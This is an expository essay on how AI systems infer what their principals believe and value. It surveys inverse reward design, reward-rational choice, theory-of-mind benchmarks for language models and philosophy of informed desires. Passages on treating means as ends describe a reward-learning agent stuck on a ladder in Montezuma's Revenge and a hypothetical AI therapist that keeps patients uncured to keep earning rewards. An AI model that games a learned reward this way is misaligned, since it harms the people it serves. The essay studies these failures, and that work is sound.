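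Inverse Reward Design tested the method in a simulation where the training maps had no lava and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Cautious robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, but in testing, one sensor's reading for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. The cautious robot went to a place that both sensors identified as the target. Both kinds of robot did worse when the stated reward depended on a program that first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference was harder. It had to explain behaviour planned from the program's labels using a simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings,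 and also work out how uncertain to be about the weights.

The designer was imaginary, and the robots were given the exact environment she had considered. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot is again given the reward functions she was choosing between and how a robot would behave under each. By contrast, the agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) optimises the stated reward as written, although that reward only approximates what the designer prefers. Such an agent would keep optimising a reward function that left out lava even after learning more about lava.

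The mayor's assistant might have a standing order to close the east gate whenever the river rises above four metres. If the mayor wrote it before the town built the hospital, it is no evidence that she would accept flooding the hospital. If she wrote it afterwards, while looking at a map with the hospital marked, it is some evidence that she had a reason to accept the risk. The assistant can find out when she signed the order, but it is harder to know what she was thinking about at the time.

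### What else could she have done?

In both the rational speech act model and inverse reward design, an observer interprets a choice by comparing it with the alternatives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to many other ways people reveal what they want. The observer lists the options the person had, works out what behaviour each would lead to, and then uses the noisy-choice model to infer the person's values from the option they chose.

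| What the principal does | What she could have done instead | What the observer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | The average value of all the behaviour that fits each instruction |
| Demonstrates a task | Done it in any other way | The value of each way of doing it |
| Pushes a robot off its path | Pushed it differently | The paths that would result |
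| Switches a machine off | Let it continue | Stopping now and finishing its plan |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The behaviour each would produce in training |
| Praises or criticises | Done the opposite | What the machine did and what she expected it to do |

For example, someone tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey by standing still, but if she had wanted that, she would probably have said so. Suppose she wants the robot either to walk along the bank or to stay put, and the action she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Her instruction allows both actions, so it is worth an average of 0.5 whichever she wants. "Stay where you are" would be worth 0 if she wants the robot to walk and 1 if she wants it to stay. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 62% sure that she wants it to walk if β is 1, and 92%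 sure if β is 5.

Even the kind of feedback someone gives can be informative. If the mayor phones and says only "stop", when she could have told her assistant to use the west gate, she may think closing any gate is a mistake. But she may also not know about the west gate. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer can easily be wrong about options nobody has listed, and Freedman and colleagues' simulations showed how harmful that can be.

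Jeon and colleagues suggest combining several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, on the assumption that each depends only on what the person values. This would mislead the assistant if the mayor gave an order and then two corrections, all based on the same outdated map. He would count one false belief as three separate signs that she wants Mill Lane flooded. The formula has no term for her beliefs, so it can't represent her mistake unless the observer adds such a term.

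### Is the principal trying to teach?

People may act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal person, who does what is best for the task, with a pedagogic one, who chooses her actions to teach the machine what she wants. They ask which assumption is safer if the machine doesn't know which kind of person it is watching.

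In their example, a robot tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person walk to her destination. If grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not fine, both take the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement should still think there is a 1/3 chance that grass is fine if it expects a literal person, but it will be certain that grass is not fine if it expects a teacher.

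To see how this affects the robots' choices, suppose for illustration that crossing the grass later gains 3 if it is fine and loses 1 if it isn't, while using the pavement gains nothing. The first robot will cross even after seeing her take the pavement, because 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is above zero, but the second will stay off the grass.

| The person is | The robot expects | Result if grass is fine | Result if it is not | Average |
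|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher | A teacher | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A teacher | A literal person | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | A literal person | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Literal | A teacher | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations always rank in this order, apart from ties, in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. Each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects, so the first row ranks above the second and the third above the fourth. The second row can't rank below the third because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as a literal person does. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching never turns out better than wrongly assuming that she is literal. A robot that expects a teacher reads meaning into choices that a literal person made for no particular reason.

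They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach.

As the theory predicts, a robot designed for people who teach did worse with literal people than a robot designed for literal people did with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the robot designed for literal people also did slightly better than the other design when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The model of a literal person was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal participants, but the model of a teacher was the better fit for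 only 70.0% of those who were meant to be teaching. Some of them may have misunderstood how to teach, or not tried.

When only 70% of the would-be teachers in a simulation taught as the model expects, the accuracy of the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90%, while the literal-minded robot's hardly changed. That fall was too small to explain the result with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in other ways. A robot that assumed a mixture of teaching and literal behaviour predicted people's moves better but didn't guess the reward any better. Milli and Dragan showed that one model can even predict behaviour better than another and yet be worse for inferring what someone wants.

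This is a reason to be careful about reading too much into an instruction, because the listener in the rational speech act model also assumes that the speaker chose her words to inform him. But it doesn't justify taking every instruction literally, because the participants were teaching by moving around a grid, which is unfamiliar, whereas people have practised making themselves understood in words all their lives. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which machines followed instructions better when they considered what else the speaker might have said.

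The danger is greatest when the principal's actions work purely as a code. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. She can make her choices purely to send the robot information, and this can work as well as any possible method. But if the robot decodes her choices differently from how she encoded them, the results can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the mayor and her old assistant had agreed that "east" meant the last gate they tried had worked and should stay as it was. A new assistant who didn't know this would close the east gate.

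## How well do language models infer what users believe and want?

When someone asks a language model for help, she is the principal. Much like the mayor's assistant, the model has to infer what she believes and wants, and then act on that inference. The assistant might say, if asked, that the mayor has probably never seen the map, but still close the east gate. Most tests of language models measure only whether a model can answer questions about what someone believes or wants, and that someone is usually a character in a story.

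### Questions about a character's mind

In a classic test for children, Sally leaves a toy on a bed, and Anne hides it under the bed while Sally is out of the room. Young children tend to say that Sally will look under the bed first. Language models correctly say that she will look on the bed, but they may be remembering the story from their training data. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) therefore used StorySim, a program that takes an outline with a few fixed events and fills in the rest of the story at random. Two older models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, answered the classic question correctly every time, but scored 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length.

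In the longer stories, characters move between rooms 100 times and see where someone goes only if they were in the same room. The model might have to work out where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. Getachew and Saparov also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her, which has the same answer but doesn't mention beliefs. Every model in this comparison did much worse on the question about beliefs. GPT-5.4, which they tested in March 2026, beat GPT-4 on that question by only 9 percentage points. Twelve students who answered questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%.

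In some of their failures, the models gave no answer rather than misunderstanding a character. GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't contain enough information, and R1 often reached its output limit before answering. When the models named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the two characters had first met.

StorySim can also test goals and preferences, and every model scored lowest on goals. In one example, Bob enters each room shortly after Frank, and the model has to say whom Bob is "clearly trying to follow". In an example about preferences, James asks Kevin how anyone could like a certain painting, and the model has to say who, from Kevin's perspective, probably doesn't enjoy paintings. Each question has one expected answer, but Bob may be going the same way as Frank by chance, and James may dislike only that painting. An answer marked wrong may therefore still be reasonable.

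### Keeping track of what someone doesn't know

Zhang's role-playing models stopped using facts hidden from their character when shown only what the character could observe. Several prompting methods similarly have the model delete whatever the character missed and then answer from the shortened story.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that models often delete the wrong parts of a story. In a sample of 50 questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered using one of these methods, the model had kept something the character didn't know in 18% of cases and deleted something the character did know in 30%. The paper's own method leaves the story intact and asks the model to write out what the character knows and doesn't know, for example that Liam doesn't know Owen moved the radish. This reduced the error rates to 2% and 6%.

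GPT-4o was also tested on conversations in which one speaker leaves and later returns. Its accuracy on questions about false beliefs was 52.5% with a plain prompt, 79.6% with the better of two deletion methods, and 91.5% when it wrote out what the speaker didn't know. On two other sets of stories, the new method beat the best alternative by 5 and 1.4 points.

The mayor's assistant could do the same by reminding himself that the water will reach the hospital and that the mayor may not know this.

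The method helps much less with inferring how people feel about events. In another test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored 85.4 out of 100 on the simplest questions about where a character thinks an object is, compared with 63.3 for the next best method. On questions about characters' attitudes, it scored 52.1, compared with 49.3. Many of the attitude questions include an instruction to assume that the character has seen everything relevant, so tracking what the character doesn't know helps little.

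*AutoToM* instead has a language model build an explicit Bayesian model of each story. The language model lists the events, proposes which hidden states matter and suggests a few possibilities for each. It also estimates the probabilities, such as how likely someone with a given belief would be to act as the character did. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, then decides whether its model of the story is good enough by calculating:

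utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of hidden states)

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is 0 when the program assigns a probability of 1 to one answer and 0.693 when it assigns 0.5 to each of two answers. The second term penalises complicated models, and α sets the size of the penalty.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. At first the program used only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believed. This left an even chance that she thought the roses were fresh, so the utility was −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. That was below the program's threshold of −0.693, so it added her goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet, and she would be unlikely to use these roses if she knew about the damage.

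Across five tests, *AutoToM* averaged 80.9, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4o alone, even though GPT-4o supplied all of *AutoToM*'s estimates. This suggests that GPT-4o contains more information about how people behave than its direct answers reflect. However, *AutoToM*'s utility formula gives certain conclusions higher scores whether or not the evidence justifies them. A single order from the mayor should leave the assistant unsure about her, but the program would revise its model because of that uncertainty. It also can't evaluate the possibility that she is protecting the school unless the language model suggests it.

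### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Inferring what someone wants from her choices requires an assumption about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models' assumptions in two ways. They first asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10.

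People's choices between gambles correlated at only 0.48 with a rule of always taking the one with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. GPT-4o gave similar results when asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble. Its answers were closer to the human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose.

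They then gave the models the reverse problem, using an experiment in which Jern and colleagues asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who takes one red sweet instead of two other sweets probably likes red ones a lot, but someone who takes one electric shock instead of two reveals much less about which shock she prefers. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People's rankings closely matched those of a Bayesian observer using the noisy-choice model.

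These models interpret choices much as people do, and people also seem to expect others to choose more rationally than they do. Stuart Armstrong proposed that machines should borrow the assumptions people use to understand one another. GPT-4o appears to have learned at least one of these assumptions in training, but that assumption is wrong for gambles. Like an observer who sets β too high, a model that overrates people's consistency will infer too much from a single choice.

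The comparison is incomplete because Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same predictions about gambles. In earlier research they cite, people expected others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they were themselves, so human observers might have made similar errors.

The models they tested in 2024 (Llama 3, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) are also old now. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and recent versions of Gemini and Claude, but on a slightly different problem, in which the models had to learn each customer's preferences from up to 125 past investments and then recommend new ones.

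Each simulated customer divided a budget between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and both were equally likely to be that one. The customers differed in their aversion to risk and in their *disappointment aversion*, which makes someone give the worse outcome more weight than its probability justifies. The most disappointment-averse customers gave the worse outcome 66% of the weight, although its probability was 50%.

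When GPT-5 had no past choices to learn from, it recommended whatever maximised the expected return, the same rule GPT-4o had expected people to follow. Recommendations generally improved as the models saw more choices, but GPT-5 learned customers' risk aversion better than their disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with customers who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned well across the widest range of customers. The customers never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models still expect real people to be too rational.

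### Requests that rest on a false belief

A model can describe a user's beliefs correctly and still fail to use them when helping her. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with a benchmark of 390 cases. In each case, the user believes something false, so doing what she asks won't give her what she wants.

For example, a programmer gets an error saying that Python can't find a package. She concludes that the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already on her computer, but her program is running in a different *environment*, which has its own set of packages. If the agent just follows her instruction, it will reinstall the package and the error will remain. To help her, it has to find out which environment the program is using and switch to the one that has the package.

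In another case, a cook wants to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water to make soup stock for a Chinese hot pot. He has used miso and curry paste this way and assumes sesame paste works similarly. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 told him the paste is a dipping sauce and suggested a different way to make the stock.

Ruan and colleagues adapted the cases from existing collections on software, personal preferences, culture and education. They took the true situation and the user's background from these sources, then had a language model invent the user's mistaken belief, what she had seen, and what she asked for. They also generated ten turns of history for each case, showing what the user did and what happened. GPT-5.2 checked the results, and the researchers discarded any case that still failed this check after five rounds of revision.

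Gemini 3 Flash turned each reference answer into a checklist of yes-or-no items, and Qwen3.8-27B decided which items an answer satisfied. The scores in the table are the percentage of items satisfied, averaged over the four subjects. "Belief" measures how well the model described the user's mistaken belief, and "solution" measures how well it dealt with the real problem. In the first column of scores, the model did these two tasks separately and solved the problem without being told to consider the user's mind. In the other columns, it had to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution.

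| Model | Measure | Separate, no history | Together, no history | Together, 5 turns | Together, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Belief | 45.6 | 54.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| | Solution | 24.4 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Belief | 45.9 | 51.7 | 62.0 | 68.3 |
| | Solution | 32.6 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Belief | 55.9 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| | Solution | 42.3 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 61.5 |

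In the first column, all three models described the mistaken belief better than they solved the problem. The two checklists may not be equally hard, so this doesn't prove that the models inferred the user's beliefs but didn't use them. Comparing the first two columns gives stronger evidence, since the model has the same information in both. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the user's beliefs and use them raised its solution score by 13 points. The other two models gained about 5 points each, though Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on the cases about preferences.

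To check whether the improvement came simply from making the model think for longer, Ruan and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol an ordinary prompt to reason step by step. The model scored 25.97 with that prompt and 37.45 when told to consider the user's mind.

They also gave models a description of the user's belief and background. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions, but descriptions taken at random from other cases made them worse on average for every model tested. So the models used the content of the descriptions, and a wrong guess about the user can do harm.

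A prompt to consider the user's beliefs may also work partly as a hint that those beliefs are wrong. The user is always mistaken in *BASIS*, so a model that doubted every request would have an advantage. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to question a sound instruction.

History made a much larger difference than the prompt, especially for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. This is partly because a single request may not contain enough evidence to find the mistake. For example, an error message about a missing package often means the package is missing. An agent that sees only the message and the request can suggest checking the environment, but it can't know that the environment is the cause. A low score without history therefore doesn't always mean that the model reasoned badly.

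Models can also learn to infer what users believe and want more accurately. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for describing the user correctly as well as for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. It also improved on the cases about culture, though it was trained only on the other three subjects. But the training and test cases came from the same process, so the improvement may not carry over fully to real users.

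All the scores are based on users whose beliefs and requests were written by a language model. Real people may be wrong in less tidy ways and leave fewer clues. Qwen3.8-27B also judged both its own answers and the other models' answers. In a sample of 300, its judgements matched human annotators' 83% to 87% of the time, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones.

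### Guessing what kind of person the user is

*BASIS* also asked the models to describe the user's background, habits and preferences, and they did worse at this than at identifying her mistaken belief. When they saw only her request and what she had observed, the three models in the table satisfied 24% to 33% of the checklist items for these descriptions. With ten turns of history, they satisfied 42% to 47%.

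A model loses a point for either omitting a characteristic or getting one wrong, so the scores don't show whether the models were cautious or made up characteristics to fit the request. Making them up would usually be worse for the user. An assistant who says nothing about the mayor's priorities can still find out what they are, but one who has already decided that she cares mostly about the market may not ask.

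None of these studies tested whether models attribute moral or political values to users from slight clues, such as a turn of phrase. Wu and Piper's work on the morals of stories gives some reason to suspect a bias towards widely approved values, because the morals that models identified varied much less between languages than the morals people identified. But the models were interpreting novels, and they might behave differently with a user who can correct them.

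### What happens in real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues also looked for mistaken requests in 100 sessions from a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They asked experienced software engineers to judge whether each instruction was complete and correct for the task. The engineers judged that 53 were complete and correct, 24 left out something necessary, 14 contained a significant error, and 9 had both faults.

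The 47% of instructions counted as faulty include many that were merely incomplete. Only 23% contained something wrong, which is closer to a mismatch between what the user believes and what is true. Still, following the instruction literally would not have been enough to finish the task in any of the 47 faulty cases, and in 19 of them it could not have worked at all.

The engineers attributed 25 of the 47 faults to the programmer's limited view of the project and 17 to preferences, experience or expertise that had led to a wrong assumption. They found no such explanation for the other 5. The engineers were judging what someone else was thinking and really needed, and they did so in hindsight, after reading the whole session.

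The researchers also chose only sessions with more than eight turns, to give the engineers enough information. Sessions where something goes wrong probably last longer, so faulty instructions may be less common in coding sessions generally than in this sample.

The agents noticed the problem and adapted to it in 9 of the 47 cases (19.1%). With so few cases, the true rate for sessions like these could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%. In 22 cases the agent just followed the instruction. In the other 16 it asked the programmer a question but still accepted the mistaken assumption. For example, an agent might ask which version of the "missing" package to install.

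## How far do known values reach into cases the principal never considered?

A coding agent that understood all those requests would still know what the programmers wanted only in the situations they had raised. Similarly, even if the mayor's assistant knew for certain what she thinks of every outcome she has chosen, refused or talked about, he would have to predict what she would think if the next storm threatened a water-treatment works that no flood has ever reached.

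de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behaviour that he doesn't want one there. He counts it among his values all the same, because he defines a value as how someone would judge an outcome if she encountered it.

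Inferring what a principal would want in new cases gets harder as whoever acts on the inference gains power. A program that chooses the next song needs to know only a listener's taste in music, and it can learn a lot from similar listeners. A machine that could change much more of the world would also need to predict what people would think of events that have never happened, with no similar cases to learn from.

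### Reasoning from one value to another

De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. The cousin presumably cares about his health, and a scorpion would threaten it. People want many things only for the sake of something else, so an observer who knows what someone ultimately wants can work out what else would help or harm it. The formula for this adds an outcome's worth for its own sake, r(o), to the difference it makes to other outcomes:

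V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own. The second bracket subtracts what she would expect if o did not happen.

In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 10% with the vaccine and 30% without it. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −30 to −10, an impact of 20. If the sore arm it causes is worth −2, vaccination is worth 18. If she were already immune, vaccination wouldn't change her risk, so it would be worth −2.

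An observer can use the formula in both directions. If he knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine, he can predict that she will want it. If he sees her getting vaccinated, he can infer that she probably wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she would like a feverish colleague to stay home. An observer who concluded that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself could not make the prediction about the colleague.

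The method requires knowing Miriam's beliefs as well as her values. If she thought the vaccine *raised* her risk from 30% to 40%, it would be worth −10 − 2 = −12 to her, even though she would dislike the flu just as much.

These probabilities must also describe what o would cause. People lay sandbags when the river is high, so streets with sandbags may flood more often than streets without them, but that doesn't make sandbags harmful. De Font-Reaulx therefore has the observer calculate what the person thinks would happen if someone intervened to bring o about.

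Suppose an outbreak of disease is worth −100 to the mayor, and her assistant knows that flooding the water-treatment works would raise the chance of one from 1% to 41%. He can infer that, by her own standards, the flood would be worth −40. But if she thinks the works closed years ago, she will expect no effect on anyone's health and may say she wouldn't mind a flood there.

### Does this make human values simple?

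De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, contrary to what many value-learning researchers suppose. His best evidence is that people predict one another's reactions to things neither has encountered. He expects such predictions to work for catastrophes too, because a catastrophe would destroy many things people already care about.

The argument shows that an observer can derive many values from a smaller number, but it doesn't show how small that number is. To use the formula, the observer still needs r(o) for everything a person wants for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx's examples of things people value include burgers, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring and the preservation of the tiger. Someone may want tigers to survive even if she never sees one and they do nothing for her health, and an observer couldn't learn this from any amount of information about her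 attitude to the flu.

He also cites neuroscience studies suggesting that the brain compares options using a common currency of subjective value. But a common currency doesn't let us predict one value from another. Shops price both bread and violins in pounds, but a customer can't work out the price of a violin from the price of bread.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines the opposite extreme, in which the reward for each outcome is independent of the rest, so he can't learn about one by observing another. It then considers a world where outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for everything in a group and independent rewards across groups. This is a deliberate simplification, but it describes part of the assistant's position quite well. He can infer a lot about how the mayor values a nursing home from her concern for the hospital, but very little about how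 she values a meadow with a rare orchid, because she may or may not care about orchids and nothing else she wants depends on them.

Even when a single value explains someone's choices, an observer can generalise from the wrong feature. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, imagine a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant who noticed only the doctors' specialty would steer her away from a surgeon who explains things well.

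To test language models on this, the researchers showed them a user's past choices, in which a value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the pairings were swapped. Nine models, the newest from April 2025, followed the value in only 30% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Explicit instructions to follow the value raised this to 33%, while reasoning step by step lowered it to 25%.

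The 30% figure is not as bad as it looks, because the user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly and she might have cared about formality. For the same reason, showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, since the instructions made clear which feature to follow. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble identifying the value from the choices. Nobody gave people the same test, and newer models may do better.

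### Mistaking a means for an end

To reason from one value to another, the observer also has to know which things the principal wants for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

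Marklund and colleagues constructed a case where this mistake leads to the worst possible result, even though the machine still pursues things that people value. The machine moves between three states. In the "common state" nothing good or bad happens, and the machine usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental goal, which carries a small penalty. From there it can move on to the terminal goal, receive a large reward and return to the common state, or it can stay at the instrumental goal and keep incurring the penalty.

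Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step, and the terminal goal gives 1,000. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Now suppose that the machine learns a mixture of the true reward and the *value* of each state, which includes the rewards a person expects to follow:

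inferred reward = (1 − m) × true reward + m × value

The number m measures how much the machine confuses means with ends. The table shows the results when m is only 0.02, with values measured relative to the common state.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 1,000 |
| Value | 0 | 979.4 | 990.2 |
| Inferred reward | 0 | 18.6 | 999.8 |

The inferred reward averages about 10 per step for a full circuit but 18.6 for staying at the instrumental goal, so the machine stays there, and the true average falls from 9.8 to −1. With these numbers, this happens whenever m is above about 0.011. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

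Even a small m can produce a large error at the instrumental goal, whose value is so high that 2% of it is enough to turn a reward of −1 into one of 18.6. The result also depends heavily on how rarely the machine can return to the terminal goal. If it could leave the common state half the time, m would have to be above about 0.57 before the machine got stuck. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an important goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

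They also show how a machine could acquire this confusion. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same starting point, and judge each partly by what they expect to happen next. The reward at the starting point is the same for both steps, so their choice depends on the value of where each step ends. A standard learning method completely confuses that value with reward. Marklund and Van Roy's method learns r and V separately to avoid this.

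Something similar happened in the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on a reward function learned from human feedback, and the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. An AI that valued these short successes for their own sake might keep producing them and never cure the patient, because the successes would end once the patient was cured and stopped coming.

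The mayor's assistant could make this mistake if the mayor praised him for moving patients upstairs during a flood. If he thought moving patients was one of her terminal goals, he would keep moving them in dry weather, when they need to rest.

### Learning how someone weighs other people's interests

In some new cases, the assistant knows what the principal values but not how she weighs the interests of the people involved. It may know that the mayor cares about safety without knowing how she would choose between a resident and a traveller who arrived that morning. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how an observer could learn how a person weighs others' interests from that person's other decisions.

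In their model, a person doesn't have a separate attitude to everyone she might meet. She gives weights to six principles, which concern herself, her relatives, her own group, all people, those with whom she exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. How much another person's welfare counts depends on which principles apply:

weight on a person = special feelings for that person + sum of the weights of the principles that apply

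Suppose the mayor gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to townspeople and 0.1 to all people. If she has no special feelings for anyone involved, a cousin who lives in the town counts for 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, an unrelated resident for 0.3, and the traveller for 0.1. She would then help the traveller instead of the resident only if the traveller stood to gain more than three times as much. The assistant can predict this even if he has never seen her deal with a traveller in danger.

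The observer learns the weights by applying Bayes' rule with the noisy-choice model. He also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights, and estimates the group's average along with each person's own weights. A few decisions by one person therefore help him interpret others in her group. This is useful when he has little evidence about someone, but at first he will misjudge a person who is unlike her group.

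Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. In some decisions, a person could give up some of her own welfare to help someone else. In others, she chose which of two people to help. The observer saw 500 to 2,000 decisions, mostly made by its relatives and other members of its group. It quickly learned how these people weighed others' interests, but remained quite uncertain about the other group.

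In the simulation, the observer could see who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, and had to infer only the cooperative relationships. The observer and the decision-makers also had the same information about what each choice would do, so if the mayor floods the hospital without knowing it, an observer using this model will conclude that she gives patients a low weight.

The model also measures all welfare on one scale, whereas people sometimes refuse to trade one kind of good for another. The mayor may refuse to trade a patient's life for any amount of market income. Weights can also depend on the role a person is acting in. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a parent who normally favours her own child should treat all the children equally when supervising a school trip. An assistant who had learned how the mayor treats her cousin at home might badly mispredict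 how she would treat him in an emergency.

### Which wants count when a belief is false?

In the cases so far, the observer had to predict what someone would want. De Font-Reaulx ends with a case where a correct prediction isn't enough. A person wants to smoke only because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health. Suppose she values the pleasure at 10 and serious illness at −200. If she thinks smoking doesn't change her risk of illness, it is worth 10 to her. If it really raises the risk by 15 percentage points, the same formula gives 10 − 0.15 × 200 = −20. He leaves open whether an AI should help her smoke.

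On *full-information accounts*, what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to those facts. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what matters is what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

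In Railton's account, the informed self advises the uninformed self because the two may need different things. A mayor who already knew where floodwater would go would not need a flood map, but she would want her uninformed self to look at one.

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one person could have all the knowledge these accounts require. To compare two lives fairly, the fully informed advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside. For someone who has only lived an Amish life, not having known any other is part of what that life is like. An advisor who had tried many ways of living could not experience it that way.

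Connie Rosati objects that the fully informed advisor may lack authority over the person she advises. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had learned every fact and vividly imagined every possible life might have changed so much that her wishes would matter no more to the original person than a stranger's.

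Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests that a person's informed self, acting as her advisor, can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational given what she knows. She must have some way to acquire the desire rationally, so the advice depends on what information the informed self could reliably convey to her.

Others would say that the smoker's actual want has authority even if it rests on a mistake, because it is her life and her decision. They can still think smoking is bad for her, since people can be entitled to make bad choices. Deferring to actual wants also protects people from anyone who claims to know their wishes better than they do. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers can justify coercing people by claiming to serve their "real" selves. In the experiments on the true self, participants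 tended to find their own politics in other people's deepest values, which is another reason to be cautious about such claims.

These objections are much weaker against correcting one belief than against imagining a fully informed person. If the smoker already cares about her health, an observer can change a single probability in the formula without changing what she wants for its own sake or having to know how she would feel after imagining every possible life. But he has to be right about the fact and about how much she cares about her health, since some people who know the risks still choose to smoke.

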